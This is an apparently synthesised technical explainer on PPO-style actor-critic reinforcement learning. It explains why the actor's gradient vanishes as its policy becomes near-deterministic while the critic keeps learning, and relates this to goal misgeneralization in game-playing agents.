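# Vanishing advantages in near-deterministic policies and the divergence of actor and critic

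## Actors, critics and the advantage signal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward from an environment. Actor-critic algorithms divide the agent into two parts. The actor, or policy, gives each action a probability in each situation, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. The critic, or value function, predicts how much reward will follow from a situation if the agent keeps acting as it currently does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this division to Barto and colleagues, who used a two-component system to balance a pole in 1983. The standard modern example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and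 Imitation Learning* (2025) counts PPO among the most widely used algorithms in the field.

The actor and the critic learn from the same experience, but the actor learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average, while the critic learns from its own prediction errors. Once the actor almost always picks the same action in a state, its learning signal there shrinks towards zero, but the critic may still have errors to correct. Whether that imbalance affects what a trained agent pursues in unfamiliar situations is an open question.

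### Values and advantages in a five-cell world

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the basic quantities with a column of five cells. The agent moves among the three middle cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and its position is the state. It has two actions, up and down. The episode ends when the agent moves up from cell 1 or down from cell 3. Moving down from cell 3 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

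The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight down from cell 2 collects the reward on its second step, for a return of 0.9. Without discounting (γ = 1), a detour upwards from cell 2 would not reduce the return, because the agent could turn round and collect the full reward later.

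Now suppose that the policy, written π, moves down with probability 0.8 in every cell. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under this policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In cell 3, for instance, moving down earns 1 and moving up leads to cell 2 one step later, so V(3) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(2). Solving this together with the equations for the other two cells gives the following values, rounded after the subtraction.

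| Cell | V | Q(down) | Q(up) | A(down) | A(up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.00 | +0.14 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.50 | +0.07 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

V rises steadily towards the reward, so it carries information about where the agent is. The advantages compare actions within one cell, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero. In cell 3, for example, 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × (−0.24) = 0. The action gap in that cell, which is the difference in expected return between the best action and the next best, is 0.30.

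### Logits, softmax and entropy

In a game with a handful of possible moves, the actor is usually a neural network that outputs one unnormalised score per action, its logit $z_a$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The policy depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two actions, a difference of about 1.4 gives the 80/20 policy of the example, 4.6 gives 99/1, and 6.9 gives 99.9/0.1. A softmax actor can get arbitrarily close to a probability of 1 but can't reach it with finite logits.

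Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The entropy of a two-action policy is 0.69 nats at 50/50, 0.50 at 80/20 and 0.06 at 99/1. A policy is near-deterministic, or saturated, in a state where it puts almost all its probability on one action. Saturation is defined per state because a policy can be saturated in most states but undecided in a few, which an average over states would hide. Many implementations add an entropy bonus to the actor's objective, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps exploring.

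### One round of training

Each round of PPO begins by collecting data with the current policy, which acts in many copies of the environment at once, for a fixed number of steps in each. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on video games, using 256 steps per copy in each round and 200 million steps in all.

The algorithm then has to estimate advantages, since nobody hands it the true Q and V. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which compares the critic's prediction before a step with the reward received plus the discounted prediction after it:

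$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This number is already a one-step estimate of the advantage. PPO usually blends it with the errors of later steps, through a rule by the name of generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate uses actual rewards before relying on the critic's predictions. A small λ makes the estimate more sensitive to the critic's errors, while a large λ makes it more sensitive to randomness in the rewards.

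In an example episode, the agent starts in cell 2 and goes down twice. The half-trained critic predicts 0.70 for cell 2 and 0.90 for cell 3. The error is 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.11 for the first step and 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for the last. With λ = 0.95, the estimated advantage of the first move is 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.20. Adding the critic's old prediction of 0.70 gives its new target for cell 2, about 0.90. The true value under this policy is 0.78, so the episode was lucky, and the critic has to average this target with those from other episodes.

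Next comes the actor's update. In its simplest form the actor's parameters θ move along

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where the average runs over the collected steps. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes the chosen action more likely. A positive advantage pushes the parameters that way, a negative one pushes them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage scales the push.

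PPO takes several passes over the same batch, which can carry the policy too far from the one that collected the data. Schulman and colleagues therefore clip the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new probability and its old one to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. At the first step the ratio is 1 and the update follows the plain gradient above. Once the ratio has left the range in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the gain from pushing it further. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, this limits the incentive to move the ratio but not the ratio itself. Even so, on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty.

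The critic's update is ordinary regression. Its parameters φ move so as to reduce the squared distance between its predictions and the targets. Side by side, and leaving out the entropy bonus, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{actor}}(\theta) = -\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2\right]$$

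Only the actor's loss depends on differences between actions. Suppose that the designer changes the five-cell world so that every action in cell 2 brings an extra 5 units of return. Both action values there rise by 5, V rises by 5, and the true advantages stay exactly as they were, so the actor has nothing new to learn in cell 2. The critic's prediction for the cell is now wrong by 5, and its loss stays high until it has relearned the value. The algebra behind this is short. For any quantity b(s) that is the same for all actions in a state,

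$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The same identity allows the algorithm to subtract V from Q in the first place: in expectation the subtraction leaves the actor's gradient alone and merely reduces noise.

The critic is not indifferent to actions altogether, since its targets come from whatever the policy did. But it has a single output per state, and its loss never sets one action against another. (Some other actor-critic methods, soft actor-critic among them, train a critic that estimates Q and so does give each action its own number.)

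Theoretical work on the relative speed of the actor and critic has mostly focused on the risk that the critic learns too slowly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the first convergence proof for actor-critic algorithms with function approximation, by Konda and Tsitsiklis in 2000, assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor. Murphy gives the practical reason that a critic that lags behind describes an outdated policy and supplies poor gradients. This advice applies to an actor that is still changing and doesn't address what happens when the actor has nearly stopped changing but the critic has not.

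### One network or two

Actor and critic can be separate neural networks, or they can share most of their layers. In the shared design, a stack of layers called the trunk turns the observation into features, and two small output heads take these as input, one producing the logits and the other a single value. Training then requires a combined loss, with a coefficient that sets the critic's weight relative to the actor's. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that features learned for one objective can help the other, but that the two gradients may differ in scale and direction and interfere in the layers they share. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared both designs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated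 levels. Compared with the shared features, the separate actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's carried 35% more. Actor and critic therefore seem to benefit from different information about an observation. Sharing a trunk also affects what it means for an actor to stop learning, because the critic's gradient can keep changing the features that the actor's head uses even when the actor's own gradient is close to zero.

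### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent is off-distribution when it meets kinds of situations that were absent from training. It often fails to act competently in them. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. The corner is a proxy, which means it coincides with the rewarded goal in training but may not elsewhere.

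Their formal definition requires that the reward in the new environment be low and that the agent's path be more probable under a mixture of reward-maximising agents than under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies, which they call devices. The second condition excludes mere incompetence, but it is practical to compute only in very small worlds. The definition treats a "goal" as a pattern in behaviour, without reference to inner intentions.

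The reason training fails to remove such a proxy is fairly clear in outline. Call a state in which the proxy and the rewarded goal require different actions a conflict state. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if conflict states are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be approximately optimal in expected return. Reward then does little to separate the two goals, and which one the policy learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm.

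A critic can also be said to have a goal, but since it does not act, its goal can only mean the feature of a situation that raises its predictions. This goal can differ from the actor's, because the critic's estimates reach the actor only as advantages, and only for states that the agent visited during training. After training, a PPO agent acts on the actor's probabilities alone, so deleting the critic would not change its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found an actor and a critic with different proxies inside one agent in the platform game CoinRun. They attributed the difference to different inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a learning system towards some solutions over others. Another possible explanation, so far a conjecture, is that the actor stops learning before the critic does, which may lead the two to develop different goals.

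## Why the gradient shrinks as one action becomes almost certain

A short calculation shows why the actor's gradient shrinks in a state where it almost always picks the same action. The calculation is exact for an idealised actor that stores a separate logit for every action in every state and follows the true gradient of its expected return. Real actors are neural networks that learn from samples, but the same factors appear in their updates.

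### The gradient for a single logit

Suppose that the logit of action a in some state rises by a small amount h. The softmax function then raises the probability of a by π(a)(1 − π(a))h and lowers the probability of every other action b by π(a)π(b)h. With the action values held fixed, the expected return from that state changes by

$$h\,\pi(a)\Big[(1-\pi(a))\,Q(a) - \sum_{b \neq a}\pi(b)\,Q(b)\Big] = h\,\pi(a)\,[Q(a) - V] = h\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

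A change of policy also affects the returns from later visits, so it is not obvious that Q may stay fixed in this step. The policy gradient theorem, a standard result, justifies it, provided that each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Writing J for the expected return from the start of an episode, the full gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

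where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove this formula and credit it to earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues.

If the agent never visits a state, d(s) is zero and the policy there stays as it is, however bad. In the states that it does visit, the size of the gradient depends on the product of probability and advantage. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero, so for the action a that the policy nearly always picks,

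$$\pi(a)\,A(a) = -\sum_{b \neq a}\pi(b)\,A(b)$$

The right-hand side contains only actions that the policy almost never picks. Advantages are bounded as long as returns are, so every term in the sum goes to zero as these actions' probabilities do. The left-hand side must then go to zero too. All the logit gradients in the state therefore vanish, whether or not a is the best action.

Gros and Zanon (2019) point out in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* that in the limiting case of a fully deterministic policy, the chosen action's advantage is exactly zero in every state. The agent therefore has to depart from its policy to learn how advantages vary between actions.

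### Two actions

With two actions the formulas become simple enough to read off. Let D be the action gap and p the probability of the better action. The policy's value lies (1 − p)D below the better action's value and pD above the worse one's, so the advantages are (1 − p)D and −pD. Multiplying each by its action's probability gives logit gradients of the same size and opposite sign, p(1 − p)D and −p(1 − p)D. (These and the following calculations leave out the visitation factor, as if there were only one state.) For D = 1:

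| p | Advantage of the better action | Advantage of the worse action | Gradient for the better action's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.999 | 0.000999 |

The advantage of the action that the agent takes almost every time approaches zero, because the policy's average value is almost equal to that action's value. The other action's advantage approaches −1, the full gap between the two values, but the agent takes that action only once in a thousand visits at p = 0.999. The gap is as large as ever, so the actor's gradient is small only because the policy gives the rarely taken action so little weight.

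For a critic that stores one value per state, the gradient is proportional to the state's visitation share times the prediction error. Unlike the actor's gradient, it has no factor that shrinks as one action becomes almost certain. In the five-cell world, the critic's error after the change to cell 2 would be 5 whether the policy moved down with probability 0.8 or 0.999.

In a neural network, the actor uses the same parameters for all states. The gradient for each parameter is the sum, over all states and actions, of the gradient for each logit times that logit's derivative with respect to the parameter. A saturated state contributes little to this sum, but its logits can still change when updates from other states change the shared parameters.

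### Logarithmic growth

How quickly does saturation set in? The usual way to find out is to let the parameters move continuously along the gradient, an idealisation called gradient flow, where one unit of time corresponds to one update at a learning rate of 1, or ten updates at 0.1. Let x be the difference between the two logits. One logit rises at the rate p(1 − p)D and the other falls at the same rate, so

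$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2D\,p(1-p) = \frac{2D}{2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}}$$

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, finds the same average motion for a learner with noisy rewards. ("Bandits" are problems with a single state, named after slot machines, and their actions are often called arms.) Without the noise, an actor that starts at even odds follows

$$x + \sinh x = D\,t, \qquad \sinh x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{x} - e^{-x}\right)$$

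When x is large, the term e^x/2 dominates the left side, so x is approximately log(2Dt). With D = 1, the actor reaches a probability of 0.9 after 6.6 time units, 0.99 after 54, 0.999 after 506 and 0.9999 after about 5,000. Each additional 9 in the probability takes roughly ten times as much training as the one before and adds only 2.3 to the logit difference.

The actor's logit difference therefore grows without limit, but ever more slowly, and its logit gradient at time t is about 1/(2t). This gradient does not depend on the gap D, because a larger gap also brings the policy closer to certainty, which shrinks the gradient enough to cancel the gap's direct effect. Late in training, the size of the actor's gradient in a state is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of action matters there, provided the gap stays fixed while the policy settles. How often the agent visits the state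 does matter, since a state with a hundredth of the visits needs a hundred times as many updates to reach the same point.

The slow approach is not peculiar to two actions. Let δ be the shortfall, meaning the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's. For a single state with K actions, a policy that starts uniform and a learning rate of 0.4, Mei and colleagues prove that

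$$\delta_t \le \frac{5K^2}{t}$$

after t updates. They also prove a matching lower bound, which holds once t is large enough and for any learning rate up to 1:

$$\delta_t \ge \frac{D^2}{6t}$$

D is again the action gap. For two actions with D = 1, the upper bound is 20/t and the lower bound is about 0.17/t. The gradient-flow solution at that learning rate is 1.25/t, which lies between them. Both bounds extend to problems with many states, where their constants also depend on the discount factor. The upper bound's constant also depends on the number of states and how well the starting states cover them.

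These results assume exact gradients, a separate logit for every action in every state, and rewards between 0 and 1. The upper bounds also require a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate and, if there are several states, a positive probability of starting in each. These conditions don't describe a network trained with PPO, so the bounds show how the softmax gradient behaves but not how long a particular agent takes to converge.

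The reason for the 1/t rate is easiest to see in continuous time. With two actions the logit gradient, p(1 − p)D, equals p times the shortfall. The gradient and the shortfall therefore shrink together, and since the improvement from a small gradient step is proportional to the square of the gradient, it is proportional to the square of the shortfall. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, derives the corresponding inequality for any number of actions:

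$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \le -\alpha\, p_*^2\, \delta^2$$

where α is the learning rate and p\* the probability of the best action. A quantity that falls in proportion to its own square falls like 1/t. If it fell in proportion to itself it would decay exponentially, which is what entropy regularisation achieves by changing the objective.

The factor p\* has so far been harmless, because an actor that starts from a uniform policy in a single state always increases the probability of the best action. For other starting points, the upper bound of Mei and colleagues contains the factor 1/c², where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training and can be extremely small.

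### Saturation on the wrong action

An actor that puts 0.999 on the worse of two actions has the same gradient as one that puts 0.999 on the better, since p(1 − p) is symmetric. The gradient points in the right direction but is tiny. By the same symmetry, returning to even odds from a given probability on the worse action takes as long as moving from even odds to that probability on the better one. With a gap of D = 1, the return takes 6.6 time units from a probability of 0.9 on the worse action, 54 from 0.99 and 506 from 0.999. At a learning rate of 0.4, 506 time units is about 1,270 updates, and a gap of 0.1 would require ten times as many.

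*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) calls this position sub-optimal policy saturation and lists three causes: the environment changes after the policy has settled, pretraining on a different task leaves a bad starting policy, or noisy updates move the policy there by accident. In a problem with many states, it can also happen because the better action in an early state depends on what the policy does in later states. An actor can settle on an action that is best given its current behaviour in those states but turns out to be wrong once that behaviour has improved.

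The escape times of the two-action example grow in inverse proportion to the probability that the better action has left. Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove a lower bound of this form. For any learning rate up to 1 there are starting policies from which the actor cannot leave a wrong action's neighbourhood before

$$t_0 = \frac{C}{D\;\pi_1(a^*)}$$

where π₁(a\*) is the initial probability of the best action and C is a positive constant. In their simulations, the measured escape time also grew in inverse proportion to that probability. They then drew random rewards and random starting policies for a problem with six actions and followed the exact gradient for 30,000 updates. In some of the 20 runs the best action still had a probability below 0.99 at the end. Those runs did converge eventually, as theory guarantees, but took many orders of magnitude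 longer than the others.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) adds that, on some problems, gradient ascent needs a number of updates at least proportional to the number of available actions, K, to leave a poor region. This is the same scaling, with 1/K in place of the initial probability.

Two actions are a friendly case, because the gradient always moves the logit difference towards the better one. With three it may not. In an example by Mei and colleagues the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the starting policy puts most of its probability on the worst action. The average reward is then 0.149, which gives the following first update:

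| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | +0.851 | +0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.751 | +0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.046 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the second-best action is five times as likely, so the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy moves away from the worst action and settles on the second-best, while the probability of the best action falls. At a learning rate of 0.4, the actor needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. When Mei and colleagues swapped the two actions' initial probabilities, giving the best action 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, the policy was close to optimal within 100 updates.

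Part of the delay comes from the small gap of 0.1 between the two good actions. The gap can't explain all of it, because with only those two actions, a policy that starts with probability 0.01 on the better one would reach even odds in about 1,350 updates. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) attribute the rest to a mechanism they call self-trapping. When the policy almost always picks the second-best action, its occasional picks of the worst action lower the average reward. This gives the second-best action a small positive advantage, which gets nearly full weight because the action's probability is close to 1. The best action has a larger advantage, but it gets hardly any weight because the policy rarely picks that action.

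At probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, for example, the average reward is 0.861. The best action's logit gradient is 0.01 × 0.139, or about 0.0014, and the second-best action's is 0.94 × 0.039, or about 0.037. The wrong action gains ground 26 times as fast. Close to this corner, the best action begins to catch up only when it is at least

$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \ge \frac{r(2) - r(3)}{2\,(r(1) - r(2))} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

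times as likely as the worst one. Since the worst action's probability also declines slowly as it becomes rare, the wait is long. Mei and Osband varied the gap between the two good actions from 0.5 down to 0.01 and found that the escape time grew faster than in proportion to 1/D. With two actions it is exactly proportional to 1/D, so the third action must account for the difference.

Mei and Osband also tested whether the trap persists in a neural network that uses the same parameters for all inputs. The network received images of handwritten digits, chose one of ten labels as its action and got a reward of 1 for the correct one. They first trained it for 1 to 10,000 steps to give the same digit for every image, then ran 10,000 steps of ordinary policy gradient. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, longer pretraining left more errors at the end. This experiment used sampled updates and shared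 parameters, so it is closer to training a real actor than any of the calculations above, although the saturation was deliberately extreme and the task had no sequence of decisions.

Sequences can make matters much worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions per state in which the exact gradient, starting from a uniform policy and from uniformly chosen states, needs at least

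$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here η is the learning rate, |S| the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The main states form a chain, and each needs at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time that the state two places before it needed. If one state took 1,000 updates, the next in that sequence would take about 32,000 and the one after it over 5 million. This doesn't contradict the 1/t upper bound, whose constant can be large enough to absorb such delays. Since Li and colleagues designed the environment to be hard, their result rules out a general promise of fast recovery and doesn't predict slow recovery in a typical task.

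The guarantee that the actor escapes also holds only for a single agent. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) describes two cooperating agents with separate softmax policies. They would do better if both chose action a than if both chose b. But when both already choose b almost always, the exact gradient pushes them closer to always choosing b, and they never escape.

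### Three reasons for a small gradient

A small actor gradient in a state that the agent visits often can thus mean that the policy is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. It can also mean that the actions are about equally good, so that D is close to zero and the gradient is small at any level of certainty. Garg and colleagues cover all these cases with one proposition, that the expected gradient is zero whenever all the probability lies on actions with the same reward. These can be a single best action, a single bad one or several equivalent ones. A softmax policy can only approach the saturated cases, but it can come close enough for the gradient to be practically zero.

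| Policy | Probability of the better action | Gap | Logit gradient | Entropy (nats) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and saturated | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Wrong and saturated | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Undecided between near-equals | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.0100 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Actions often have nearly equal values when rewards are distant and discounting is mild. In the five-cell world with γ = 0.999 and a policy that otherwise goes straight down, moving up once from cell 2 only delays the reward by two steps, so the values of the two actions differ by 0.002. With that gap, an actor starting from even odds would need about 27,000 time units to reach a probability of 0.99 for the better action, compared with 54 for a gap of 1.

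Entropy separates the undecided policy in the table from the two saturated ones, but it isn't a reliable test for saturation in general. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy puts a probability of 0.002 on the best action and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two, its entropy is about 0.7 nats because it is undecided between those two. But it almost never picks the best action, so its gradient is only about 0.002 in length, even though its expected reward is almost 1 below the maximum.

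Neither the gradient nor the entropy shows whether a saturated policy favors the right action. The advantage of the rare action does, since it is −0.99 if the policy is right and +0.99 if it is wrong, but the agent has to take that action to observe it. Even a perfect critic doesn't remove this need, because when the policy is wrong, it correctly predicts the low return without indicating that another action would have done better.

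An actor that has learned to pursue a proxy almost always takes the right action in most training states, because the same action serves both the proxy and the rewarded goal there. In a state where the two conflict, the actor can be almost certain to take the wrong action, which makes the gradient small. If that state is also rare, the gradient is even smaller because it is weighted by how often the state is visited, d(s). For example, if the state accounts for one visit in a thousand and the better action has a probability p of 0.001, the product d(s)p(1 − p)D is about a millionth of D, the gap in value between the two actions.

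## What remains of the signal when it is estimated from samples

In practice, an actor follows a gradient averaged over the actions the agent happened to take, rather than the expected gradient. A near-deterministic policy takes some actions so rarely that this average becomes unreliable.

### One visit at a time

Take again a state with two actions, an action gap of D and a probability p for the better action. Each visit pushes the better action's logit by the advantage of the action taken, times the derivative of that action's log-probability. The derivative is 1 − p if the agent took the better action and −p if it took the worse one. If the advantages are exact, only two pushes are possible:

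| Action taken | Share of visits | Advantage | Push on the better action's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | p | (1 − p)D | (1 − p)²D |
| Worse | 1 − p | −pD | p²D |

Both pushes favor the better action, but they differ greatly in size. With p = 0.99 and D = 1, taking the better action gives a push of 0.0001 and taking the worse one gives 0.98. Weighted by how often they occur, the two add up to the expected gradient p(1 − p)D. The worse action's share of that sum is exactly p, so 99% of the expected gradient comes from the 1% of visits where the policy takes the worse action.

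The standard deviation of a single push is √(p(1 − p)) · (2p − 1) · D for p above one half. Dividing the expected gradient by it gives the signal-to-noise ratio per visit:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{2p-1} \approx \sqrt{1-p} \quad \text{for } p \text{ close to } 1$$

When the two actions are equally likely, both pushes equal 0.25D, so there is no noise. As the policy approaches certainty, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero, although more slowly than the gradient. Averaging over N visits multiplies the ratio by √N, so the actor needs roughly 1/(1 − p) visits before the signal is as large as the noise.

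| p | Expected gradient (D = 1) | Signal-to-noise per visit | Visits needed for a ratio of 1 | Chance of no worse action in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 97 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.032 | 997 | 90% |

These figures are optimistic because real advantages contain noise from random rewards and from later decisions. If that noise has standard deviation σ, the ratio becomes

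$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;D}{\sqrt{(2p-1)^2D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The gap now matters. With D = 0.1, σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the actor needs about 10,000 visits instead of 97.

The critic, by contrast, can learn without the agent taking the rare action, because every visit yields a return to compare with the prediction. If the prediction is wrong by e and the targets are full returns, the critic's signal-to-noise ratio per visit is e divided by √(p(1 − p)D² + σ²). This ratio rises as the policy becomes more deterministic, because the agent's choices then add less variation to the returns.

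### A batch without the rare action

At p = 0.99, more than a third of batches with 100 visits to the state contain only the common action. With exact advantages, such a batch still moves the logit in the right direction, but by only 1% of the expected gradient.

In practice the advantages come from a critic, whose errors can easily be larger than 0.01, the true advantage of the common action when D = 1. If the critic's prediction is 0.05 too low, the estimated advantage is 0.06 and the push is six times as large as it should be. If it is 0.05 too high, the estimate is −0.04 and the batch lowers the logit of the better action.

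This error in the critic's prediction does not change the actor's expected update. It is the same for both actions, so it cancels for the same reason that the algorithm can subtract V. At p = 0.99, for example, 99 small updates from the common action balance one large opposite update from the rare action. In a batch without the rare action, the error doesn't cancel, and the actor's update mostly reflects whether returns were above or below the critic's prediction, and hardly reflects which action is better. The effect per batch is small, since each update from the common action is scaled by 1 − p, and the critic can correct its prediction from the same batch.

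### Rescaling a fading signal

PPO implementations usually normalise the advantages before the update. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, give the formula, which subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat{A} - \text{mean}(\hat{A})}{\text{std}(\hat{A})}$$

In the two-action state, the standard deviation of the exact advantages is D√(p(1 − p)). The expected gradient after normalisation is therefore

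$$\frac{p(1-p)\,D}{D\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.99 this is 0.099 instead of 0.0099. The gap has dropped out, so the normalised update is equally strong whether the choice is worth 1 or 0.001. Under gradient flow, the difference x between the two logits now satisfies

$$2\sinh(x/2) = t$$

With normalisation, an actor that starts at even odds reaches a probability of 0.9 after 2.7 time units, 0.99 after 9.8, 0.999 after 32 and 0.9999 after 100. Without normalisation and with D = 1, reaching 0.9999 took about 5,000 units. Each additional 9 now takes about three times as much training as the one before, rather than ten times. Recovery speeds up equally, so an actor with a probability of 0.999 on the worse action returns to even odds in 32 units instead of 506.

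However, normalisation adds no information. It multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so a reliable estimate still takes the same number of visits. PPO also computes one standard deviation for a batch that covers many states. A saturated state benefits from the division only if most of the batch is saturated too, because otherwise the unsaturated states keep the standard deviation large.

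Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. In a batch where the agent took only common actions, the true advantages are all close to zero, so the spread in the estimates comes mostly from random rewards and from critic errors that differ between states. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and nothing else varies, normalisation multiplies them by 20. A more accurate critic leaves smaller errors, which normalisation multiplies by a larger factor, up to a limit set by the small constant that implementations add to the denominator.

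Adam, the optimizer that Ilyas and colleagues used for PPO, has a similar effect at a later stage of the update. It divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If a gradient shrank slowly and without noise, Adam's steps would hardly shrink at all. With noise, the average step is a fraction

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

of the full step, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio of a batch. For 100 visits per batch and exact advantages, the fraction is 0.97 at p = 0.9, 0.71 at 0.99 and 0.30 at 0.999, while the raw gradient falls by a factor of 90. Once s is well below 1, the step shrinks like √(1 − p), the same rate as with normalised advantages.

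This calculation assumes that the policy changes slowly and that a parameter affects the policy in only one state. In a neural network, each parameter's gradient combines contributions from many states before Adam rescales it. Adam can enlarge the total, but it can't restore the share that comes from states where the policy has become nearly deterministic.

### Gradient quality in simulated robots

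Ilyas and colleagues made an early and detailed attempt to measure how good sampled gradients are. They used PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), to train policies for the simulated robots Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. Each update used about 2,000 steps of experience, as was common at the time. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This measure ignores length, so noise in a gradient affects it but shrinkage does not.

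One test compared ten estimates of a frozen policy's gradient, each computed from independent experience. Another compared estimates of the Humanoid agent's gradient with an approximation of the true gradient computed from ten million steps. Estimates from 2,000 steps had low similarity to one another and to the true gradient, and some had zero or negative correlation with the true gradient. The agents still improved. The estimates became worse as training progressed and were worse for Humanoid, the hardest task.

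The critics' predictions matched their training targets closely, even on held-out data, but there they missed the true values by about 50%. One possible reason is that the targets include the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match its targets and still be wrong about returns. On their training data, the critics' error relative to the actual returns was also small, which suggests that they had partly fitted the particular returns in their batches.

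Agents trained with a poor critic still earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without any baseline, although the critic only slightly reduced the noise in gradients estimated from 2,000 steps. Ilyas and colleagues reduced it much more with a nearly exact value function, fitted to five million steps from the current policy. They had expected critics to help more as training went on, but the similarity between gradient estimates fell, which suggested the opposite.

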